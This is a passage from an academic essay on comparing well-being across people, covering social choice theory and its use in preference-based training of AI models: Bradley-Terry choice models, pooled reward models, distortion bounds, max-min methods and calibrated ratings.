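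The planner then applies the same transformation to everybody's numbers to make each person's well-being a concave function of their goods. Without this step, a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one with the same preferences could lower the total. The planner may apply another concave function to express aversion to inequality, and then sums the results.

Piacquadio calls the rule opportunity-equivalent utilitarianism and derives it from six conditions. Besides Pareto, continuity and separability, three concern fairness:

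- Transfers from richer to poorer people with the same preferences do not make things worse.
- A gain to any other person can make up for one person's loss of everything they have.
- The planner does not treat anybody as less deserving, for example by always preferring to give a smaller bundle to somebody else.

These conditions don't determine which series of sets to use. Piacquadio thinks this lets society decide how much each good matters, but that decision also determines how Ann compares with Ben.

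Even the choice of measurement unit can change whether a policy raises or lowers total utility. In Piacquadio's example, two analysts agree that person A's utility is c^(2/3) × l^(1/3) and person B's is c^(1/3) × l^(2/3), where c is consumption and l is leisure. One measures consumption in thousands of dollars, the other in dollars. Switching from thousands to dollars multiplies A's utility by 100 but B's by 10. Suppose a policy raises A's utility by 1 and lowers B's by 5 when consumption is measured in thousands. Total utility falls by 4, but it rises by 50 when consumption is measured in dollars. Both analysts have estimated everyone's preferences correctly. Piacquadio argues that comparing people is an ethical choice, which should not be left to whoever prepares the data.

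Mandler (2016), in *Distributive justice for behavioral welfare economics*, compares people separately for each group of goods instead of using a single index. A planner might compare what schooling does for Ann and Ben, and what health care does for them, without deciding how schooling compares with health care. If the supply of each is fixed, and the benefit of one does not depend on the other, the planner can find the best division of each separately. If utilities are also strictly concave, only one overall division is best. But if Ann gains schooling at the expense of Ben's health care, the planner has to compare the two kinds of benefit or leave the options unranked.

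### How the measure can reverse a tax reform

Caradonna and Raines, in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, show that the choice of measure can decide between two taxes. Three households buy two goods and have the utility function

u = (√(θx₁) + √((1 − θ)x₂))²,

where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts they buy and θ is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Both goods cost 1 at first, so each household spends a share θ of its income on good 1. The first two households have an income of 1 and the third has an income of 2. Together they buy 2.3 units of good 1 and 1.7 units of good 2.

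Reform A raises the price of good 1 by 10/23, and reform B raises the price of good 2 by 10/17. If we treat the price changes as small, each reform raises one unit of revenue. The table shows the total loss to households under five measures. The first two come from Caradonna and Raines, and the others follow from the same formulas.

| Measure of utility | Loss under A | Loss under B | Better reform |
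|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of u (unit: equal percentage increase in both goods) | 0.65 | 0.88 | A |
| Money metric, reference prices 2 and 1 | 1.55 | 1.31 | B |
| Money metric, reference prices 1 and 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Neither |
| Money metric, reference prices 1 and 2 | 1.21 | 1.44 | A |
| Unit: equal addition to the square root of good 2 | 0.75 | 0.66 | B |

With a percentage increase as the unit, a household's loss is the price rise multiplied by the share of income it spends on the good, so the third household's higher income doesn't give it more weight. With money metrics, its higher income does give it more weight, and the reference prices also matter. A high reference price for good 1 gives extra weight to households that like it, which counts against taxing it. If the reference prices are the actual prices, 1 and 1, each household's loss is the tax it pays, so the reforms tie.

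Caradonna and Raines call the sum of the money metrics at prices of 2 and 1 incoherent because these utilities fail their test for a common unit. At one unit of each good, the three gradients sum to zero when weighted by 6, −9 and 4, and these weights sum to 1. Taking logarithms solves this problem because the reference prices only multiply each household's score by a constant. The logarithm turns that into an added constant, which cannot affect the choice between reforms.

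But the final row of the table shows that coherence does not settle which reform is better. We can represent the same preferences by

√x₂ + √(θ/(1 − θ)) × √x₁.

Adding the same amount to √x₂ raises every household's utility by that amount, so these utilities have a common unit too. A planner who adds them up chooses B. The money metric at prices of 2 and 1 may be incoherent, but it leads to the same choice as this coherent measure.

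### What the common-unit test shows when goods are private

In the tax example, utility depends on a bundle, and the common unit changes every household's bundle by the same rule. A social state in Roberts' sense is larger because it describes what everybody receives. With three households and two goods, it has six dimensions, and each household cares about only two of them. The test no longer excludes anything when it is applied to these larger states.

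Utilities with independent gradients always pass the test, as in the town with the noisy library. Private goods make the gradients independent for any number of people. If people care only about their own goods, each person's gradient is zero in every dimension that describes someone else's goods, so no gradient can be a weighted sum of the others. Caradonna and Raines note that every choice of utility functions then has a common unit, though the unit generally differs between choices.

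Suppose Ann's utility is the number of loaves she receives, and Ben's is the number of books he receives. The common unit is then one loaf for her and one book for him. If we double his utility, the unit becomes one loaf for her and half a book for him. Consider a policy that takes three loaves from Ann and gives Ben two books. With the first unit, she loses 3 and he gains 2, so the planner rejects the policy. With the second, she still loses 3 but he gains 4, so the planner accepts it. Their preferences give no reason to favour either unit.

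Even the money metrics from the tax example pass the test on six-dimensional states, where their common unit is a rule that enlarges each household's bundle until its score has risen by 1. They fail Caradonna and Raines' version because it requires the unit to be the same change in a bundle, whoever owns it. The test needs this requirement to exclude the money metrics, but the requirement is a substantive assumption about welfare, since it implies that the same addition to the same bundle benefits everybody equally. A planner might defend it for apples and loaves, but if Ann receives only bread and Ben only books, there is no shared bundle to which it could apply.

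The result also depends on people caring only about their own goods. If Ann and Ben both receive bread and each cares only about having more than the other, their tastes are directly opposed and they have no common unit.

### Personalised and shared AI systems

This difference between private and shared outcomes matters for AI systems that adapt to each user. Suppose responses can vary in length, accuracy and formality. If 1,000 users all receive the same response, their preferences concern the same three dimensions. They will rarely have a common unit, so the test may reject every scale. If each user receives a separate response and cares only about that one, the social state has 3,000 dimensions. A common unit then always exists, but one also exists however each user's utility is rescaled, so the test rejects no scale.

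The result is the same even if the personalised versions run on one underlying model, as long as each user has at least one setting that matters only to them. The user's gradient has a nonzero entry for that setting and everyone else's has a zero, so the gradients are linearly independent.

Personalisation removes many conflicts, since Ann can have long answers while Ben has short ones. But developers still have to divide limited computing power and staff time. Suppose a month's work could either help Ann's assistant solve 6 more of every 100 coding problems or help Ben's correctly answer 4 more of every 100 medical questions. The developer should help Ann if a coding problem counts as much as a medical question, but Ben if a medical question counts twice as much. Ann's and Ben's preferences about their own assistants don't determine which weighting is right.

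The developer could try comparing users against a reference, such as a series of general-purpose models, each better than the last. Each user would say which model is as good for them as their personalised assistant. Suppose Ann uses hers only for coding and Ben uses his only for medical questions, and each assistant succeeds 40% of the time. In one series, the first model succeeds on 10% of coding problems and 5% of medical questions, and each later model adds another 10 and 5 percentage points. Ann's assistant then matches the fourth model and Ben's matches the eighth, so Ann counts as worse off. In a series with the two rates swapped, Ben counts as worse off, although neither assistant has changed.

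Money could replace the series of models, with each user saying how much they would pay for their assistant. But if Ben has twice Ann's income, he may offer more than she does simply because he can afford to.

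## What choices and ratings reveal about units and levels

Developers usually ask people to choose between two responses or, less often, to rate a response on a scale. Cardinal full comparability requires a common unit and common levels. Pairwise choices provide a common unit only if the developer assumes that everyone chooses equally consistently, and they can't provide common levels. Ratings might provide both, but only after the developer corrects for how each person uses the scale.

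### What one person's choices determine

People don't always pick the response they like better, and the Bradley-Terry model uses these lapses to measure the strength of a preference. Let each person i have a utility function uᵢ and a consistency bᵢ. The chance that they pick A over B is then

1 / (1 + e^(−bᵢ(uᵢ(A) − uᵢ(B)))).

Suppose Ann picks A 88% of the time. The formula gives 88% when her consistency times her utility difference is 2. The difference could be 2 with a consistency of 1, or 20 with a consistency of 0.1. Asking her the same question a million times would measure the 88% more precisely but would not separate the two factors. If she were perfectly consistent, she would pick A every time and reveal only her ranking.

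The formula contains only differences in utility, so choices don't reveal utility levels. Adding 100 to all of Ann's utilities changes none of her choices. Since annotators compare responses to the same prompt, the developer could add a different constant for each prompt without changing her choices, so they don't show whether she was better served on a coding question than on a medical one. *ResponseRank* (2025), which presents a method for learning preference strength, similarly notes that comparisons determine a reward model's scores up to one added constant only if chains of comparisons link all the items. If people never compare items from different domains, there is no basis for comparing scores between those domains.

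Choices alone therefore determine each person's utilities only up to a separate scaling factor and a separate constant. This is cardinal utility without comparability, which Sen showed is not enough to escape Arrow's theorem. If the developer assumes that bᵢ is the same for everyone, the scaling factor is common to all, which gives unit comparability. The constants can still differ between people, so no assumption about consistency gives full comparability. With unit comparability, the developer could add up utilities but could not apply maximin or the two-person rule with k = 1/3.

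Researchers commonly assume that all annotators are equally consistent. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) formally assume this in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) builds it in by adding random noise of the same size to every annotator's utilities. *The Sign Estimator* does the same and also sets everyone's utility for one "outside option" to zero, which makes people's utility levels comparable, but only by assumption.

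There are good reasons to doubt the assumption. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) treats an annotator's consistency as their commitment to the task, with zero meaning that they label at random. If that is right, Ben may seem to care less than Ann when he is only in more of a hurry. Benavoli and colleagues warn about forced choices between incomparable options, which also look like noise. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to these choices would give a small utility difference, even if a great deal is at stake either way.

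Some improvements are also easier to notice than others. Almost everyone might prefer a response with a spelling mistake corrected, while only 70% notice that another response gives the wrong dose of a drug. Whitfill and Slocum argue that choice frequencies can be a very poor measure of how much an improvement matters, and found that the Bradley-Terry model poorly predicted how strongly annotators said they preferred one response to another. They add that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of any two responses, so a developer cannot observe how consistently Ann chooses between them.

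### Pooling people who disagree

Even if everyone is equally consistent, pooling their choices can reverse the order of average utilities. Suppose 60% of annotators favour A by 2 and 40% favour B by 4, and everyone has a consistency of 1. The average difference is

0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4,

so B has the higher average utility. A's supporters pick A 88.1% of the time, and B's supporters pick A 1.8% of the time. Overall, annotators pick A with a frequency of

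0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.018 = 0.536.

A single reward model has to match this 53.6% with one gap in score, so it scores A about 0.14 above B. It ranks the two responses in the wrong order, even though every annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly and the data is unlimited.

The error arises because the logistic curve flattens. B's supporters already pick B 98.2% of the time, so a stronger preference would barely change their choices. If they favoured B by 40 instead of 4, the average difference would fall to −14.8, but annotators would still pick A 52.8% of the time.

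No analysis of the pooled choices can fix this, because a population in which everybody favours A by 0.14 would also pick it 53.6% of the time, and in that population A does have the higher average utility. Halpern and colleagues explain that the same problem arises, even with only two responses, for any formula in which the chance of choosing a response is not a linear function of the utility difference.

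Recording who made each choice solves only part of the problem. With enough repeated choices, a developer could learn that the exponent in the formula is 2 for A's supporters and 4 for B's, but two explanations would still fit those values.

| Explanation | Consistency of B's supporters | How much they favour B | Average difference | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is equally consistent | 1 | 4 | −0.4 | B |
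| B's supporters are twice as consistent | 2 | 2 | +0.4 | A |

Questions with known answers might help to decide between the two explanations. If A's supporters answer 88% of these questions correctly and B's supporters 98%, the second explanation looks better, because B's supporters are also more consistent when they have no special stake in the answer. If both groups do equally well, the first looks better. But this method assumes that everyone cares equally about getting the known answers right, and that people take as much care over these questions as over the ones they disagree on.

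*The Sign Estimator* describes how pooling gives less weight to people with stronger preferences. It assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, and that the differences between responses follow a normal distribution. The pooled model then points in the direction of a weighted average of people's tastes, with each person weighted by the average variance of their choices. The variance of a choice between two responses is 0.25 for someone equally likely to pick either response, and about 0.018 for someone who picks one of them 98.2% of the time.

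The proposed remedy is to train the reward model to agree with as many choices as possible, instead of fitting how often each response is chosen. In theory, this recovers the order of average utilities if tastes are spread symmetrically around the average, because the majority then always prefers the response with the higher average utility. In simulations with AI-generated personas modelled on real users, this method reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%.

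In the example with 60% and 40%, tastes are asymmetric, and this method also picks A. Whether tastes are symmetric depends on the units. If half the annotators seem to favour A by 3 and the other half seem to favour B by 3, the average difference is zero. But if B's supporters are twice as consistent as A's and really favour B by only 1.5, A has the higher average.

Halpern and colleagues report that a developer with only one comparison per annotator cannot tell an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong, opposing preferences. A second comparison from each annotator, along with some assumptions about how preferences depend on features, lets the developer work out which types of annotator exist and how common each is. The time someone takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel. These methods reveal differences that are lost when answers are pooled, but comparing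 utilities across types still requires an assumption about consistency, or about how response times relate to utility in slow and fast readers.

### The Borda count as an estimate of utility

With more than two responses, pooled training ranks them by Borda score. At the best fit, each response's predicted chance of beating a random rival equals the chance in the data, which is its Borda score. Raising a response's score in the model raises its predicted chance against every rival, so ranking responses by model score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied this result to language models trained on feedback from people who disagree.

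When people always choose the response they like better, a response's Borda score is its average percentile in their individual rankings of all the responses. Pooled training therefore gives a one-percentile rise the same weight for everybody. Suppose Ann's utilities for five responses are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 100, and Ben's are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Moving from the second-best response to the best raises the Borda score by as much for Ben as for Ann, although she gains 97 units of utility and he gains 1.

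Roberts defended the Borda count in 2006 by considering a utilitarian planner who knows only people's rankings. This planner has no reason to think that the gap between Ann's first and second choices is larger or smaller than the gap between Ben's third and fourth. The planner therefore expects every step to be the same size, gives each step a value of one and adds them up, as the Borda count does. The common unit comes from the planner's expectations rather than from the rankings, and Roberts presents the result as an estimate that involves some conjecture.

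The defence is weaker when a developer has information beyond the rankings. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains an assistant to advise school students on applying to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the assistant learns to mention them less. A developer who knows what the grants are for has good reason to think the low-income students' preference is stronger, but treating every step as equal ignores that knowledge.

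Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, except for some unusual distributions, pooled training ranks responses by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for every response. The Pell Grant case violates this condition because opinions about the grants vary far more than opinions about most other advice. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such choices. The Borda count can produce a different order even when the majority favours the response with the higher average in every pair.

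### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much these errors can reduce average utility. They put everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that everyone's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with the same consistency b. A training method's distortion is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average the trained model delivers, in the worst case over all populations and with unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means the model may deliver only half of the achievable average utility.

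If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(b/2) × (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b))

when there are many possible responses. Nash learning achieves exactly this figure. For standard training without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, Gölz and colleagues prove an upper limit equal to the square of the figure. They also show that its distortion is at least about b when b is large. The table applies their formulas to three levels of consistency.

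| Consistency b | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper limit for standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantees get worse as people choose more consistently, because only their inconsistent choices reveal how much they care, and these become rarer.

To prove the lower limit, Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which either response is equally likely to win any comparison. Take b = 5, and suppose about 2.5% of people have a utility of 1 for one special response and 0 for all the others. Everyone else has a utility of 0 for the special response and 0.01 for the others. The strong preference of the few offsets the weak preference of the many, so the special response wins half its comparisons. The other responses tie with each other because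 each person values them equally. The comparison data therefore can't distinguish the special response from the others, even though its average utility is about 0.025 and theirs is less than 0.01.

Nash learning meets the limit because no rival beats the model it produces more than half the time, not even the model with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues bound the logistic curve with straight lines to turn this statement about win rates into one about average utilities. The distortion figure is the curve's slope at a utility difference of zero divided by its average slope between 0 and 1.

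The penalty for drifting from the starting model can make standard training much worse. Suppose b = 10 and there are three responses. One person in 5,000 has a utility of 1 for response B and 0 for A and C. Everyone else has 1 for C, 0.1 for A and 0 for B. Because of B's few supporters, B beats C slightly more often than A does. If C appears in the data far more often than A and B, the reward model learns mostly from comparisons with C and scores B above A. This would be harmless if the trained model could choose C. But if the starting model almost never produces C, the penalty keeps C rare, and training moves the model towards B even though A's average utility is about 500 times as high.

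Gölz and colleagues prove that distortion in such cases can grow exponentially with b, and without limit for some ways of selecting pairs to compare. The same results apply to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Nash learning keeps its original guarantee.

These results are a reason to prefer Nash learning if a developer's goal is average utility on a scale from 0 to 1. But they assume that scale. Distortion is a ratio, so it also requires a meaningful zero, which cardinal full comparability does not provide. In the population with 2.5% enthusiasts, choosing an ordinary response loses about 60% of the achievable average. Adding 1 to everyone's utility reduces the loss to about 1.5%, although every comparison of levels and gains stays the same.

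Brodkey and colleagues extend the guarantee to groups of users, such as people who share a setting or an interest. Their method gives different groups different mixes of responses and needs only one comparison per user. With unlimited data, it achieves the best possible distortion for every group, even when the groups overlap. That distortion approaches 1 for a group whose members share a favourite response that the model is free to give. They tested the method with people's ratings of four coffees, using simulated comparisons for training. On average, distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

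This approach avoids one comparison between groups because it measures each group's result against the best single mix for that group. If all the utilities in one group doubled, its ratio would not change. The method still averages utilities within a group, so those utilities need a common unit.

### Protecting the worst-off group

A developer may want to help whichever group is doing worst, which requires comparing levels between groups. In 2024, Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues argued that standard training may follow a majority and ignore a minority. Their max-min method fits a separate reward model to each group and trains the language model to raise the lowest of the groups' average rewards.

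People's comparisons do not determine which group is lowest. In this example, the second version adds 3 to both of the first group's rewards.

| | Response A | Response B | Max-min choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group, original | 1 | 3 | |
| Second group | 4 | 2 | |
| Lowest reward, original | 1 | 2 | B |
| First group, plus 3 | 4 | 6 | |
| Lowest reward, after adding 3 | 4 | 2 | A |

Both versions predict the same choices within each group, since the differences between scores are the same, but max-min picks a different response under each version. A developer has to fix the constants, for instance by setting each group's average score to zero. That decision wouldn't change which response wins if the developer were adding up rewards, but under max-min it determines which group counts as worst off.

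One could instead measure each group's gain over the starting model and maximise the smallest gain. This treats all groups as equal at the start, even if the starting model answers one group's questions fluently and another's badly, so equal gains would preserve that gap. The rule still needs a common unit. If one group's annotators hurry and choose less consistently, the reward model underestimates their gains, so the group can appear to need help when it doesn't.

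Some later methods minimise the largest training loss across groups, a goal that Brodkey and colleagues contrast with their own guarantee about utility. Training loss measures how badly a model predicts people's choices, so developers can compare it between groups without knowing anything about utility. But it is a poor measure of who is badly off. If one group's members choose at random, no reward model can get the expected loss per comparison below 0.69, and the group may still have the highest loss however good the answers it receives are.

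Siththaranjan and colleagues take another cautious approach. They learn a distribution of scores for each response and judge the response by a low percentile. They tested this on a dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The test prompts were jailbreaks, designed to trick a language model into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one in 25% of cases. Ranking answers by the bottom 1% of their score distribution reduced this to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

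The low percentile works well here as a warning that annotators disagree about a response. To read it as the welfare of the worst-off people, a developer would have to assume that the same score means the same level of welfare for everyone.

### What ratings add

If Ann gives a response 80 out of 100 and Ben gives it 60, the scores look like levels. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports such ratings from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored 68,371 responses. Participants scored each response on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but did not show participants the number, so that earlier scores would not anchor later ones.

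Kirk and colleagues chose a slider partly because it lets people express how strongly they prefer one response to another. They acknowledge that the scores are noisier than rankings and harder to compare between people. Levels are also hard to compare because participants wrote their own prompts, often about values or controversial subjects. If Ben's scores are lower than Ann's, he may be a harsher judge, or he may have asked harder questions and received worse answers.

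PRISM's opening survey avoids this problem because everyone rated the same statements. Participants largely agreed that it was important for a model to be factual, fluent and helpful, with average scores of 86 to 89 and standard deviations of 14 to 16. The importance of a model reflecting their values received an average score of 54, with a standard deviation of 26. Differences in how people use a slider probably don't explain all of this spread, since the same people rated every statement with the same kind of slider. But scores near the top of a scale have less room to vary, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the spread is real disagreement.

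Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, used the PRISM ratings to estimate how people's use of the scale differs. The method starts with one reward model for everybody and converts its score r into a predicted rating for each person:

rating = αᵢr + βᵢ.

The offset βᵢ moves all of a person's predicted ratings up or down, and the slope αᵢ stretches or compresses them. Most people gave too few ratings to estimate these numbers reliably, so Raj pulled each estimate towards the population average, more strongly for people with less data. For 1,394 participants, the typical prediction error was 23.3 points with this method, 8.6% lower than the 25.5 points with one offset and one slope for everybody.

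Individual offsets, which capture where people place their ratings, reduced the error by 7.5% on their own, and individual slopes by only 0.7%. People's units may still differ a lot, because the shared model predicts ratings only roughly, so adjusting its slope may have little effect. The slope also reflects more than units, since it measures how a person's ratings respond to the model's scores. Ann might have a low slope because she uses only the middle of the slider, because she cares less about the differences, or because she disagrees with the model about which responses are good. Raj attributes the variation in slopes mainly to differences in values.

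The offsets are ambiguous as well. Ann's ratings might average 80 and Ben's 60 because she is more generous with points or because the models served her better. Subtracting the difference is right only in the first case. Individual offsets improve the predictions in both cases, so the smaller error does not show which explanation is true. The developer could not guess the offsets from demographic data either. Of six characteristics that Raj examined, only gender had a statistically reliable link to the offsets, and it explained less than 2% of the variation.

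### Do people use scales alike?

Researchers can separate generous rating from satisfaction by using "calibration questions", which ask for ratings but have the same objective answer for everybody. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) developed this method for well-being surveys in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, and put the questions to about 3,350 workers on the online platform MTurk. The workers used the scales in substantially different ways, and the differences correlated with demographic characteristics. Benjamin and colleagues describe each person's scale use with a "shifter", for where they centre the scale, and a "stretcher", for how widely they spread their answers. The shifter affects comparisons of levels, and the stretcher affects comparisons of both units and levels.

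Correcting ratings could change a developer's decision. Suppose two calibration items have true values of 30 and 70. Ann rates them 40 and 60, so her ratings are half the true value plus 25. Ben reports the true values.

| | Ann | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of response A | 65 | 40 | 105 |
| Rating of response B | 55 | 55 | 110 |
| Corrected rating of A | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Corrected rating of B | 60 | 55 | 115 |

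B has the higher total in the raw ratings, because Ben's preference for B looks stronger than Ann's preference for A. After the correction, Ann's preference is stronger and A has the higher total. The corrected ratings also have common levels, so a planner could apply maximin to them and would then choose B.

Calibrated ratings are therefore the only kind of evidence here that could support full comparability. They do so only if people use the scale the same way for their own satisfaction as for the calibration items, and if equal satisfaction means equal welfare. The second assumption is harder to check. If Ann expects little from a chatbot, a mediocre answer may fully satisfy her, and asking her to rate objective facts would not reveal this.

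The sample is another limitation. Kaiser, who reviewed the study for The Unjournal, a publisher of research evaluations, called the method a major innovation but wanted evidence from more diverse and reliable samples.

A shifter and a stretcher also can't capture every answering habit. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that some people answer questions about life satisfaction using only a few focal values on the scale. The effect is large. Education predicts who does this, and so does income, though less strongly. Ignoring this habit has led researchers to underestimate how much income adds to life satisfaction. If Ben rounds every answer to the nearest focal value, shifting or stretching his answers won't correct them, because rounding has removed the smaller differences.

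A separate dispute is whether the steps on a scale are equally large, even for people who use it in the same way. The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang revived it in 2019 by arguing that rankings of groups by average happiness may depend on how the steps are spaced. Suppose half of one group report a life satisfaction of 0 and half report 9, while everyone in another group reports 4. The first group has the higher average, at 4.5. But if true satisfaction is the square root of the reported number, the first group averages 1.5 and the second averages 2, which reverses the ranking.

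Similar results from cardinal and ordinal analyses of life satisfaction are weaker evidence for equal steps between ratings than they seem. Many economists had thought the question settled, and Fabian et al. (2024) describe an influential 2004 study that found it made little difference which approach researchers used. But the usual ordinal method, ordered probit, assumes that true satisfaction is normally distributed. Fabian et al. show that if the reported answers are also normally distributed, this assumption already implies equal steps.

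Behaviour provides more independent evidence. In 2022, Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald analysed about 700,000 observations from long-running surveys in three countries. People who reported lower satisfaction with their job, home or partner were more likely to leave it later, and the relationship was close to a straight line. This suggests that the steps on the satisfaction scale are roughly equal on average. It doesn't show that Ann's steps are as large as Ben's, because a population in which some people stretch the scale and others compress it could produce the same line.

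A developer could adapt calibration questions by asking all annotators to rate the same set of responses, whose factual errors experts had already counted. This would show who is generous and who spreads their ratings widely when judging accuracy. For the questions about values that PRISM was designed to collect, no response has a known value that is the same for everyone, so the developer would have to assume that people's rating habits carry over from questions about accuracy.

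## Whose comparisons are used when people disagree

Annotators can disagree about how much an answer helps or harms other people, even after calibration questions have corrected for differences in how they use the scale. For example, if a longer answer helps a beginner but wastes an expert's time, two annotators who use the scale in the same way may disagree about which effect is larger. Roberts' theorem on full comparability starts from a single utility profile, so somebody has to choose between such judgments or merge them before the theorem applies.

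### Two observers

Suppose a policy helps Ann and hurts Ben. One observer, Dora, thinks Ann gains twice as much as Ben loses, while another, Emil, thinks Ben loses twice as much as Ann gains.

In the 1996 article on objective comparisons, Roberts considered rules that combine every observer's comparisons into a single set. Unlike Arrow's planner, such a rule must compare people as well as rank states. Under mild conditions, very few such rules are possible. If the observers compare only levels and differences, one observer's comparisons must always prevail. If their numbers also have a meaningful zero, as on a ratio scale, the rule must have the Cobb-Douglas form, which raises each observer's number to a fixed power and multiplies the results.

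Roberts found a similar problem with social choices in *Valued Opinions or Opinionated Values* (1992). A planner may weigh some people's gains against others' losses, but must rely on one person's opinion of how large the gains and losses are.

A numerical example shows why compromise is difficult.

| | Ann before | Ann after | Ben before | Ben after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora's view | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
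| Emil's view | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The two views could be averaged, but the result would depend on Emil's choice of scale. With his current numbers, Ann's average gain and Ben's average loss are both 1.5. If he expressed the same judgments in numbers twice as large, Ann's average gain would be 2 and Ben's average loss 2.5, so the compromise would favour Ben although Emil had not changed his mind.

Another compromise is to multiply Dora's number by Emil's and take the square root. This is a Cobb-Douglas rule that treats the observers equally. Doubling Emil's numbers now multiplies every merged number by √2, which doesn't affect the comparison between Ann and Ben. But Emil could also add 2 to all his numbers without changing his comparisons of levels or gains, and that would change the result.

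| Emil's numbers | Averages: Ann's gain, Ben's loss | Square roots: Ann's gain, Ben's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.41, 1.41 |
| Doubled | 2, 2.5 | 2, 2 |
| Raised by 2 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.55, 1.46 |

Averaging works if the observers share a unit, because then nobody may double Emil's numbers alone. The square root works if each observer's scale has a fixed zero, because then nobody may add 2 to an observer's numbers. Full comparability allows both changes, so both compromises fail.

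One could also merge the observers' exchange rates directly. Dora's rate between Ann's gain and Ben's loss is 2 and Emil's is ½. The geometric mean of the two is 1, whatever units they use. This method runs into difficulty when Ann's gain has two parts, as in this example, where both observers measure her gains against the same loss to Ben.

| | Dora | Emil | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First part of Ann's gain | 4 | 1 | 2 |
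| Second part | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Whole gain | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The merged parts add up to 4, but the merged whole is 5. The contradiction disappears if Dora and Emil agree on the relative size of Ann's two gains, perhaps because both accept the scale derived from her choices among gambles. If they also accept Ben's scale, they disagree only about the rate for converting one scale to the other. The geometric mean of their rates then gives consistent gains, though it still doesn't show who is better off.

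### Everyone gets a veto

Arrow's theorem applies here, with observers in place of voters and person-state pairs in place of social states. Each observer has cardinal utilities for the pairs, but nobody can compare one observer's scale with another's. If the merged ranking of two pairs must depend only on the observers' utilities for those two, then by Sen's argument about cardinal utility, only each observer's ordering of the pairs matters.

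Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, examine what such disagreement means for the view that well-being consists in satisfied preferences. Some defenders of this view compare people's well-being using extended preferences, which are each person's rankings of person-state pairs. Harsanyi and Arrow thought everyone's extended preferences would ultimately coincide. If they don't, the theory needs a rule for combining them.

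Greaves and Lederman consider Arrow's demand for a complete ranking too strong, because some lives may really be incomparable. Without that demand there need not be a dictator, but they prove a result that is almost as damaging. They assume that:

- The rule follows unanimous strict preferences.
- It satisfies independence.
- If one life is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third.
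- It treats people alike, although it may give everyone extra say about their own life.
- People's possible preferences are sufficiently diverse.

Under these assumptions, every person has a veto over every comparison. If even one person would rather be Ann than Ben, Ben can't count as better off than Ann.

The proof first shows that there is exactly one group whose agreement settles every comparison and whose members each have a veto. If this group left somebody out, swapping that person with a member would give a different group. Since the rule treats people alike, the new group would have the same powers, which is impossible because only one group has them. So the group must include everybody.

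In any large country, at least one rational and fully informed person probably prefers a life with less education. If one life counts as better than another only when everyone prefers it, then a life with more education isn't better than an otherwise identical life with less. The same goes for health and pleasure, so almost no two lives are comparable. Greaves and Lederman find this unacceptable, since Queen Victoria was clearly better off than an average Roman slave.

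They consider three ways to avoid the result. The first is to apply the rule only to the preferences people actually have, which may not be very diverse. But people could have had other preferences, and the theory must also determine who would have been better off in those cases. The original result applies to a rule that covers all these possibilities.

The second option is to allow that Ann is better off than Ben, and Ben better off than Cal, without Ann being better off than Cal. This needn't produce a cycle, but Greaves and Lederman expect most people to give up the preference theory before accepting that.

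Greaves and Lederman recommend the third way, which is to drop independence. The Borda count does this, but it scores options by their position in each person's ranking. Someone willing to use positions that way could compare them across people's ordinary rankings and wouldn't need extended preferences. They see more promise in rules like Kemeny-Young, which picks the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the individual rankings. Suppose the 23 voters in Conitzer and colleagues' example were observers ranking three lives. Kemeny-Young would choose the ranking B, C, A, which has 30 disagreements, over C, A, B, which has 32. But the rule ignores how strongly people hold their preferences and yields no units, so Greaves and Lederman suggest looking for a version that works with utilities. They don't know of a concrete solution.

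### Judging what is good for somebody else

Observers may also disagree with the person whose life they are judging. A companion paper, *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (2016), illustrates this with Olga, who values academic life, and Neil, who values a banker's salary. Suppose everybody would rather be Olga in banking than Neil in banking, and would rather be Neil in academia than Olga in academia. If well-being follows each person's preferences about their own life and also respects unanimous extended preferences, it runs in a circle:

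1. Olga in academia is better off than Olga in banking.
2. Olga in banking is better off than Neil in banking.
3. Neil in banking is better off than Neil in academia.
4. Neil in academia is better off than Olga in academia.

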